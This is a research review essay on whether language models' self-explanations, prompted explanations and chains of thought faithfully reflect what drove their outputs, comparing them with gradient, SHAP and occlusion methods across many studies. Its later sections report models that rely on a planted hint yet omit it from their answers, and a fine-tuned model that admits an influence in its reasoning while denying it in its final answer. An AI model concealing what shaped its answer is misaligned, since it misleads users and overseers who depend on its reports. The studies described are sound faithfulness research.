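*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) evaluates self-explanations for both faithfulness and agreement with people. Its newest version covers Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and compares the words these models name against scores from gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation. As words are removed from the text, the label's probability falls fastest for the self-explanations.

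The apparent advantage of self-explanations depends partly on how their words were ranked. The models named words in no particular order, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by the measured effect of masking each one. When they ordered the words randomly instead, the probability fell less.

The "not good" classifier shows how much ranking the words can raise the score. Suppose a model lists both words as important without ranking them. In random order, their average AOPC is 0.476, halfway between the scores for the two possible orders. Ranking them by their masking effect puts "not" first and raises the AOPC to 0.571, the highest possible score. This gain comes from occlusion, since the model's list gave no order. If a model listed every word in a text, the test would measure only occlusion. A fair comparison would re-rank the top gradient words in the same way or use random order for both methods.

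Gradient-based scores are also at a disadvantage in this test, because they often favour structural tokens, which take up places near the top of the ranking. The researcher should remove these tokens before ranking if the user only wants to know which of the review's words mattered. If the user wants to know everything that affected the output, the tokens belong in the ranking, and the self-explanation is incomplete because it leaves them out.

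### Why the results differ

Fayyaz and colleagues and Randl and colleagues both tested gradient times input on Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. Their results broadly agree where masking changed the model's answers. On MedicalBios, masking the words from the model's self-explanation flipped more labels than masking the words chosen by gradients. On the food notices, the phrases the model named were among the most faithful explanations. The apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes mostly from Mistral, Llama 2 and the fine-tuned models.

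That pattern suggests that the quality of self-explanations, unlike that of gradients, depends on how well a model follows instructions. If this is the main reason for the gap, gradients should lose much of their lead in newer and larger models. But the studies also differ in their prompts, tasks and masking methods, and even Gemma 2B, the weakest model in either study, named phrases that did well on the food notices.

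The number of masked words probably matters too. Fayyaz and colleagues masked about a quarter of the words in an e-SNLI pair at once, matching the number the annotators had chosen. Randl and colleagues kept masking words until none were left. A method that finds one decisive word and then several useless ones could score well in the second test but only moderately in the first, if the label flips only when two words disappear together. Running both tests on the same explanations would settle this without a new method.

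### Larger models

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier study to a third task and to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reached the same conclusion. The self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decisions. The researchers describe the named phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. So increasing model size, at least up to 70 billion parameters, was not enough to make self-explanations reliable.

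Edits seem to improve more with scale. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to change their own labels with minimal edits to film reviews and e-SNLI texts. They then gave each edited text back to the model in a new prompt. With the simplest request, the label flipped in this percentage of cases:

| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
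|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94 | 94 |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate, but the gains level off in larger models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, which should add about 37 points, yet Llama gained only 2 on film reviews and 22 on e-SNLI. Much of the overall effect comes from the smallest models, which can hardly do the task.

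The larger models also placed a larger share of their edits inside the text that annotators had marked. On film reviews, the share rose from about 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.59 for the largest. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. A simpler explanation is that a capable model can turn a negative review into one that any competent reader, including the model itself, would call positive, without any knowledge of its own workings. Checking whether Qwen's edits flip Llama's labels as often as they flip Qwen's own would help distinguish these explanations.

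One of their variations comes closer to testing lists of words, because the model first names the words that caused its label and then edits only those words. This usually made the edits smaller and closer to the human annotations. For the three largest Qwen models, however, it lowered the flip rate on both tasks, so the explanations revealed less about what would change the model's answer. On film reviews, the 72-billion-parameter model's flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. The named words may have left out some that mattered, or the restriction may have made it harder to write a good edit.

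*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) found that free-text explanations are generally not sufficient for the model's answer, and that their sufficiency is only weakly related to model size. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which uses tables of data instead of texts, found that models can usually reverse their own predictions but change far more than they need to. When asked for the smallest possible change, they often fail to reverse the prediction. A high flip rate can therefore come from heavy editing, which gives little evidence of which details mattered.

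A user can at least check an edit before relying on it. In the first study by Randl and colleagues, Llama 3's edits reversed its label for 94% of the film reviews but only 29% of the food notices, where it tended to replace "salmonella" with "E. coli", which belongs to the same class of hazard. *Mind the Gap* addresses this by sampling many edits at a high temperature and keeping one that works. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, nine attempts would produce at least one valid edit about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.71^9 \approx 0.95$), though harder texts will need more attempts. In that paper's experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The result is trustworthy because of the check rather than the model's self-knowledge, and gradients could also be used to propose words to edit.

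The work by Kalyvas and colleagues doesn't include gradients, so it can't show whether the 72-billion-parameter Qwen explains itself better than its gradients do. The experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers could ask the model for exactly $k$ words straight after its label, replace any invalid ones, take the top $k$ words by gradient from the same prompt, and mask each set in turn. They would also need to compare both sets with a random set of $k$ words and check that the model doesn't give nearly every masked text the same label.

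## Can a prompted LLM find the words that drive a separate encoder?

A closed LLM can also explain another model. A researcher picks a classifier with available weights, computes its gradients, and asks the LLM to score how important each of the same words is to the same output. Both explanations then describe the same classifier, so their raw AOPC scores are comparable.

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could find the words that drive a separate encoder. GPT-4o did far worse than SHAP or Integrated Gradients, although it already had the numbers required for the task.

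### GPT-4o as the explainer

The classifier is BioLinkBERT, an encoder for biomedical text, which the researchers had fine-tuned to predict whether a clinical study's methods are rigorous. It classified 88% of the validation articles correctly. For the experiment, they chose 200 articles spread evenly over the classifier's predicted probabilities. This sample included many hard cases, and accuracy fell to 70.5%. The 200 articles contained 80,901 tokens, about 400 each.

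GPT-4o worked through a tool that masks chosen tokens and returns the classifier's logits and its probability of "rigorous". The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a definition of "importance".
2. It calls the tool to mask every token separately.
3. In each of ten further rounds, it picks 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask and receives the results.
4. It revises its definition.
5. It writes a score for every token, 20 tokens at a time, with all the earlier results still in its context.

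One prompt, GPT-index, gave the model only the number of tokens. The other, GPT-token, also gave it the tokens themselves and the criteria that human appraisers use to judge rigor.

Some tokens count against "rigorous", and masking them should raise its probability. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a signed version of AOPC:

$$\frac{1}{K_+ + K_-}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K_+}\big(P(x) - P(x^{+i})\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{K_-}\big(P(x^{-j}) - P(x)\big)\right]$$

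Here $P$ is always the probability of "rigorous", and $K_+$ and $K_-$ are the numbers of tokens with positive and negative scores. The text $x^{+i}$ has the $i$ most positive tokens masked, and $x^{-j}$ has the $j$ most negative ones masked.

Suppose an explanation of a film review's "negative" label scores only two words, giving "hate" a positive score and "interesting" a negative one. The probability of "negative" is 0.9 with no words masked, falls to 0.4 when "hate" is masked, and rises to 0.95 when "interesting" is masked. The signed AOPC is (0.5 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275. If the explanation had both signs wrong, the signed AOPC would be −0.275.

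| Explainer | All tokens | Tokens with positive scores | Tokens with negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-index | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-token | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

The gap between GPT-4o and the two conventional methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, is far larger than the uncertainty. The 95% intervals for all tokens run from about 0.20 to 0.25 for the conventional methods and from about 0.01 to 0.04 for GPT-4o. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated at 0.367 with each other, while GPT-4o's scores never correlated above 0.032 with either. Both conventional methods picked out words about study design, such as "randomly", "blind" and "pilot". GPT-4o scored "pilot" as evidence of rigor, which contradicts both methods and the human criteria.

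GPT-4o was also the slowest explainer and cost about one dollar per article. At that price, explaining all 53,219 studies in the main database would cost more than $50,000.

### Lost between the results and the scores

GPT-4o sensibly defined a token's importance as the change in predicted probability when that token is masked. It started with this basic definition for all 200 articles under both prompts and kept it in all but one case. It had also received the probability with each token masked, so scoring a token by occlusion took only one lookup and one subtraction. A lack of data can't explain the failure either, since SHAP needed only 86 masked copies for a text of 512 tokens and GPT-4o had several hundred.

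The clearest evidence is the inconsistency between GPT-4o's scores under the two prompts. Both prompts gave it the same single-token results from the same classifier, and it defined importance in nearly the same way each time. The two sets of scores should have been almost identical, but their correlation was 0.083. This finding doesn't depend on whether SHAP, Integrated Gradients or the deletion test is right.

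Zhou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's errors to a limited ability to reason from the masking results. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge, is that it may have had trouble matching positions in a long list. To score token 217, it had to find one entry among several hundred similar rows of numbers and subtract without a calculator. Comparing its scores with the occlusion values already in its context would show how often it copied the wrong row, and would need no new queries, but they don't report this comparison.

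The negative AOPC for negatively scored tokens could also mean that GPT-4o had reversed its signs. Zhou and colleagues flipped every sign, found that the overall AOPC fell to −0.019 and −0.028, and concluded that a sign error was unlikely. However, flipping every sign must reverse the overall AOPC, apart from the effect of ties, as it did in the example with "hate". The check therefore provides no evidence beyond the original overall AOPC values being above zero, and GPT-4o could still have confused the signs in some batches of 20.

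The negative values may simply mean that masking almost any token lowers the probability this classifier assigns to "rigorous". That probability is 11.7% for a text made only of padding, while the sampled articles average about 50%. Randomly chosen tokens would then get a negative AOPC if the explainer labeled them negative and a positive AOPC if it labeled them positive. An explainer that labels most tokens positive could therefore end up above zero overall even if its labels were unrelated to the classifier's behavior. GPT-4o's 0.025 may be no better than chance, and shuffling its scores among the tokens of each article would show whether it is.

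These results don't show whether a model can report on itself, because GPT-4o took no part in BioLinkBERT's decisions and so had no self-knowledge to draw on.

### Other possible causes

A deletion test favours SHAP, which gets its scores by masking, but this bias can't account for the gap, because Integrated Gradients did equally well without masking and GPT-4o did use masking. The padding baseline for Integrated Gradients leans towards "not rigorous", which may inflate the scores of tokens that support "rigorous". The 0.326 in the table therefore calls for some caution, although SHAP did as well overall without that baseline.

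GPT-token received word fragments from another model's tokenizer. GPT-index received no fragments and did about as badly, so the fragments were probably not the main problem. Scoring whole words might still have helped by shortening the list of results.

The lack of an occlusion baseline is a more serious problem. An article may mention randomization several times, so masking one mention changes little. GPT-4o could then have copied every masking result perfectly and still scored well below SHAP. Zhou and Shah found that occlusion scored about 0.1 lower than SHAP on comprehensiveness even on film reviews that averaged only 19 words. Without the baseline, nobody can tell how much of the gap between GPT-4o and SHAP comes from GPT-4o's mistakes and how much from the weakness of occlusion on long texts.

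Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the cause lies in the model's pretraining and architecture rather than the prompt. Their experiment can't support that because it tested only two variants of one prompting strategy, without worked examples, on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Sixteen examples instead of hundreds

An earlier experiment gave the LLM much less to keep track of. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to classify the sentiment of reviews. They showed GPT-4 which words they had removed from each of 16 copies of a review and how the classification changed each time, then asked it to rank the most important words. The table shows how much the predicted probability changed when they removed the top one to three words, averaged over 100 reviews per dataset.

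| Explainer | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general request | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 0.349 | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| LIME, 16 altered copies | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.396 |
| LIME, without that limit | 0.382 | 0.486 | 0.429 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.263 |
| Random words | 0.271 | 0.291 | 0.304 |

Kroeger and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 beat the gradient-based methods, but this is less impressive than it sounds because those methods did badly. Integrated Gradients did worse than random words on two of the three datasets, and all six gradient-based or layer-based methods did worse than random words on IMDb. Something was probably wrong with how the researchers computed or ranked those scores. LIME with 16 copies is a fairer comparison because it had the same amount of information as GPT-4. GPT-4 came close to LIME, and most of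 the differences between them could be due to chance, since the standard errors were about 0.04.

GPT-4 may not have needed the 16 copies, since it could have guessed that "great" matters to a sentiment classifier. Asking it for the top words without the results would show how much it learned from them. The same paper has better evidence from tables of data, where the prompt called the features A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 couldn't guess from their names. When it explained a linear model that predicts whether blood donors return, its top features matched the model's largest coefficients 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. For a model that predicts reoffending, the figures were 76% and 31%. GPT-4 can therefore extract importance from a short list of results. However, when two features mattered about equally, it tended to list them alphabetically, and with the general request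 it named the top feature in the reoffending model correctly only 1% of the time.

Explanations got worse when Kroeger and colleagues put too many examples in the prompt, whereas LIME improves with more data. The explanations got better when the prompt stated the change in input and output instead of the raw values, because GPT-4 no longer had to calculate the differences. These findings help explain GPT-4o's later failure, since it had hundreds of results in its context, all of them raw outputs.

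Kroeger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 a few explanations from a conventional method and asked it to explain a new case in the same way. With only four examples, GPT-4's explanations closely matched those of the conventional method. This is easy when the model being explained is linear, because gradients rank the features in the same order for every input, so GPT-4 could copy the order from an example.

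### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

LLMs more often explain other models by turning an existing method's output into readable prose. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys this use among others. The existing method determines the word scores, and the LLM only describes them, well or badly.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the LLM at an earlier step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 altered versions of a text, keeping some words unchanged and replacing the others with fluent alternatives, so the versions have no gaps. Half of them are meant to keep the label and half to change it. A BERT classifier labels the versions, and a regression like LIME's, rather than the LLM, calculates the scores.

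The scores were compared with the words that people had marked in 150 texts. Each figure is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Explainer | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |

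This tests plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as fidelity. Their method is also more likely to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, which could push the scores towards human choices whatever the classifier does. LIME's scores are suspicious too. Its 0.255 is far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, better than LIME-LLM. This could happen if LIME had explained the opposite class, which would also fit its score near 0.5 for film reviews, where half the texts were positive and half negative.

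A current model can go further and write the whole calculation. GPT-4o was working under an older arrangement, in which every tool result enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes this arrangement, where the model must "eyeball" the data, as "slow and error-prone". Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a newer arrangement for current Claude models, in which the model writes a script that calls the tool in a loop and processes the results. Only the script's final output enters the context.

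With such a script, an LLM could compute BioLinkBERT's occlusion scores in a few lines of code that get the probability for the full article, mask each token in turn, subtract each new probability from the original, and sort the results. A current LLM would very probably get this right, but comparing its scores with SHAP would then compare two algorithms rather than an LLM and an algorithm. The LLM could also run SHAP or, if AOPC were known to be the test, a direct search like Zhou and Shah's.

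An LLM could still help by choosing which words to mask. Occlusion misses redundant words, but an LLM could mask related words, such as "randomized" and "randomly", together. GPT-4o did choose combinations to mask, but it also wrote the scores, so we don't know whether its choices were good. Researchers could test the choices by using them in LIME's regression and comparing the result with one from the same number of random masks.

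An LLM could name "randomized" as important to BioLinkBERT without masking anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a more ambitious task, working out what individual components of language models do. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well when it read a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component. It could also reproduce some published findings from memory or guess them from superficial cues. A comparison therefore needs a control in which the LLM receives no results, or a classifier whose important words are hard to guess. The benchmark *FIND* (2023) takes the second approach with artificial functions of known structure, which LLM agents query and then describe.

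In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, design new prediction models for tables of data and revise them to be accurate and easy for an LLM to interpret. This approach avoids having to explain an opaque model.

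## Does a chain of thought show what drove the answer?

Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. It reads like an explanation, but the model also uses it as input when writing the answer. The words that drove the answer may therefore be in the prompt, the reasoning or both.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model reads "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" and writes "The writer hates the movie, and an interesting plot doesn't make up for that" before answering "negative". Given the review and this reasoning, the probability of "negative" is 0.99. Deleting "hate" from the review but keeping the reasoning lowers the probability only to 0.97, a direct effect of 0.02, because the reasoning still contains "hates". If the model instead writes new reasoning after the deletion, it answers "negative" in 40% of replies,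 compared with 95% for the complete review, so the total effect of "hate" is 0.55.

For a prompt $x$, a word $w$, an answer $y$ and reasoning $r$, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = P(y \mid x, r) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus w}, r)$$

$$\text{total} = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus w})$$

The total effect of a prompt word is calculated from probabilities that cover all the reasoning the model might write. A gradient map of the answer reflects only the word's direct effect.

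### Saliency with and without reasoning

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this question in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They tested three open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), on four tasks with 50 questions each. The tasks were classifying film reviews, working out which way up a coin was after two people had each either flipped it or left it alone, solving school maths problems and answering common-sense questions. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, which gave either the answer alone or a brief explanation followed by the answer.

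The researchers marked the question words that a person would consider relevant, such as the numbers in a maths problem. They scored these words by gradient times input and by a gradient norm. They also used a contrastive version of each method, which explains why the model preferred its answer to a particular alternative.

With reasoning, GPT-J's scores for the relevant words fell on all four tasks with all four methods, although Wu and colleagues had expected them to rise. They suggest that the scores were diluted because the model had more text to take into account. Some of the influence may also have moved to the reasoning. For one film review, the word "positively" in GPT-J's reasoning stood out in the gradient-norm map of its answer. Such a shift would fit Nguyen's later finding that words a model has generated can receive more credit for its answer than the question does.

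The scores were also more stable with reasoning. They changed less when the researchers reworded the maths and coin questions, except for GPT-Neo on the coin questions, and they varied less over 20 sampled replies to the same question. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes a model treat the question more consistently. But they compared raw scores. If every score shrank to a tenth of its size, the differences between wordings would shrink equally, without the model becoming more consistent. Dividing the variation by the average score would show whether any gain in stability remains.

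These models were also too small to benefit much from reasoning. GPT-J solved one in 50 maths problems without it and two in 50 with it, although its accuracy on film reviews rose from 50% to 64%. In one reply, it wrote that "visually bland" has a positive connotation, then labelled the review positive. That reason is unconvincing, but it may well have led to the label.

Larger models with better reasoning create a different problem for gradients. Their reasoning usually states the answer before the final answer begins, so the model only has to copy it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured the loss on answers to maths problems in four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The loss was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 with the reasoning in place, and 1.24 to 1.65 higher without it. A loss of 0.0036 corresponds to a probability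 of 0.996, so the loss gradient is close to zero, as in the very confident version of the "not good" classifier.

Mishra scored attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, by how much the loss rose when each was disabled. The ranking based on the answer after reasoning barely correlated with the ranking based on the answer without reasoning (rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.12). The after-reasoning ranking was also poor at identifying which heads the model needed. When Mishra used it to choose which heads to remove from the two smaller models, they lost 28 and 32 more points of accuracy than when the ranking came from the loss on the reasoning. The results for the larger models were inconclusive. Word scores probably have the same weakness, since a heat map of the final answer may mainly show where the model copied it from.

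### Scoring the prompt and the reasoning together

One remedy is to explain every step of the reasoning as well as the answer. AttriCoT, a method from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, splits the prompt into units $x_s$, such as sentences, and the output into units $y_t$, such as reasoning steps. It deletes each unit in turn and measures how the log-probability of every later unit changes. It then fits a linear model:

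$$\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The $\alpha$ values score the prompt, and the $\beta$ values score the earlier reasoning. In effect, this is occlusion applied to sentences and steps.

The prompt's importance relative to the reasoning was highest in the first steps, fell as the reasoning developed, and rose again about 50% to 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think models return to the question at that point to check an answer they have just reached, but have not yet tested this.

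They also compared AttriCoT with prompted explanations, in which the model that had written the reasoning, or the larger GPT-OSS-120B, ranked the earlier units by their importance to each later one. They then deleted the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and recorded how far the log-probability of the later unit fell. This table shows the scores on school maths problems, and higher is better. The first three models were trained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model.

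| Ranking method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B (DeepSeek) | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking sentences | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Prompting the same model (best prompt) | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |
| Prompting GPT-OSS-120B (with an example) | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

The masking method is adapted from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which blocks attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The deletion test favours both the masking method and AttriCoT because they work in a similar way to the test. A cheaper method that altered the attention weights in a single layer did no better than the best prompted rankings, so access to the model's internals was not enough by itself to outperform them. The comparison includes neither gradients nor a random ranking, so it can't show how informative the prompted rankings were.

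AttriCoT deletes a step without changing the later ones. The deleted step can look unimportant because a later step repeats it, as "hate" did in the example with fixed reasoning.

### Which steps change the outcome?

Resampling avoids this problem, because the model writes a new continuation each time. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. If $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the reasoning before step $a_t$, then

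$$A(s_t, a_t) = P(\text{same final answer} \mid s_t, a_t) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid s_t)$$

"Same" means the answer the model originally reached, whether or not it was correct. To estimate the probabilities, they let the model finish its response 50 times from each point and count how often it reaches that answer.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance of its eventual answer stayed the same. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This step uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The two sentences look like the same kind of check, and a reader can't tell from the wording which one mattered.

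With 50 samples, the standard error of an advantage can reach 0.1, so a single comparison is too noisy to reveal a small effect. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts in the probability over many steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. Such steps are rare. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off, they made up 1.8% of the steps in one test set of maths problems.

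Du and colleagues then asked LLMs to estimate each step's advantage by reading the text. Even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the labels, because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The researchers estimated the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, by using half of the samples to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about a ninth of this ceiling on one test set and a sixth on the other. The model that had written the reasoning was one of the weaker judges, so having the same weights did not help much.

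Models trained for the task did better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the steps, they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the first test set when the final answer was wrong, about half of the ceiling. They scored at most 0.10 when the answer was correct, although the ceiling was above 0.5. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The generating models had at most 8 billion parameters and the judges at most 32 billion, so a much stronger judge might score closer to the ceiling.

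A step can be necessary and still have no advantage, meaning that it doesn't make the right answer more likely. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and would get it right however often it started again. The model needs to work out each part, but no single step has an advantage, because the model would have taken an equivalent step anyway. They overlook this when they discuss thinking mode. With thinking on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the chance of success is also high from the start if the model needs its reasoning and reliably gets it right.

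Advantage is more revealing when something in the prompt settles the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. For some runs, they added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model's verdict matched the suggestion for 37% of the stories without the cue and 95% with it, while the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the prompt drove the answer, and most responses contained reasoning that looked like deliberation but did little to change the outcome.

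### Text compared with activations

LLM judges may have done poorly because the information is missing from the text or because they fail to extract it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares the text with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues count a step as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. They tested five open models on two sets of maths problems, keeping only problems that the models solved with reasoning but usually failed without it.

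First they tried to shorten each chain of thought by removing steps, starting with those ranked least important. One ranking came from gradients, which measured how strongly each step influenced the probabilities of later steps. Another came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, and a third was random. The table shows the percentage of steps left when they could remove no more, averaged by model on the larger set of problems. A lower figure means the method found a smaller set of steps that was still enough.

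| Ranking | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |

Across both sets of problems, gradients did better than Gemini in all ten comparisons and better than random order in nine, but they led random order by at most four percentage points. Gemini did worse than random order every time, so the gap between gradients and Gemini overstates how informative the gradients were.

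Nikankin and colleagues then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a step's activations whether the step was removable. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. It used only the activations up to the end of the step, so they contained this information before the model wrote the steps that depended on that one.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples and Gemini received none. The labels also came from the gradient method, although the researchers ran a control with other labels. A text classifier trained on the same labels did better than Gemini but worse than the probe.

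They conclude that the text alone is probably not enough. But their probes worked about equally well on the activations of a different model that had only read the same reasoning. That model's activations depend on nothing but its own weights and the text, so the text must contain the information in some form, though prompting does not seem to extract it. These results are consistent with the weak performance of prompted explanations elsewhere, but they give little support to the idea that a model has private knowledge of which steps mattered.

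The trained models in Du and colleagues' work also read the text, yet they did badly on correct answers. The different definitions may explain this. In the logical expression, a step the model can't do without would count as important under Nikankin and colleagues' definition but have no advantage under Du and colleagues' definition.

### Influences that the reasoning or the answer leaves out

Reasoning can also omit an influence. Researchers often test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases across 12 open reasoning models in which the model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The hints included a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

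| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would usually not learn of the hint. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the 12 models acknowledged the hint at an average rate of about 87.5% in their reasoning and 28.6% in their answers.

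These figures are rough. Young searched for common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. Young did not check what each model would have answered without the hint, so some of these wrong answers may have had nothing to do with it.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, deal with the last problem by measuring influence directly. Suppose a user asks a trivia question and adds "I think the answer is Lisbon". If the model answers "Lisbon", the researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model answers "Lisbon" at most once, and as non-influential if it does so at least three times. They leave out cases where it does so exactly twice. If the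 model rejected the suggestion when the user made it, they also count it as non-influential.

This definition depends only on the model's answer. A suggestion is non-influential if it makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, or if it pushes the model towards some third answer.

The researchers told each model to end its reply with a line naming any information that its answer depended on, or "none". They scored these lines by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it didn't name. Always naming the suggestion scores 0.50, and so does never naming it. On 1,708 questions, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are five of them:

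| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Most of the eleven models hardly ever named a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often did, but it named suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference. It would have scored best on a test that counted only omissions.

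Zhou and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to state in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. The result was the same when they left the final line out of the training, so the model had not simply learned to end with "none". A model can therefore report an influence in its reasoning and deny it in the answer a few lines later.

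Their own method, CREDIT, trains the final line directly. It measures whether the information was influential, then rewrites only the last line of the model's own replies to match. On 105 test questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

A simple rule could achieve part of this success. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score 0.76 to 0.89, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer on its own. It is harder to tell which of the agreeing answers depended on the suggestion. On that test, the rule scores 0.50 by definition, while three of the trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82. This is good evidence that they learned something about when their answers depended on a suggestion. They may have learned to recognise questions they could answer unaided, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect.

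The skill also depended on what the training covered. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at reporting the influence of search results, from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and helped with some kinds not used in training, but barely helped with notes in the system prompt. It also made the model contradict itself more often. When the model drafted the last line in its reasoning, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of replies, compared with 2% before training.

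### From steps and sources to single words

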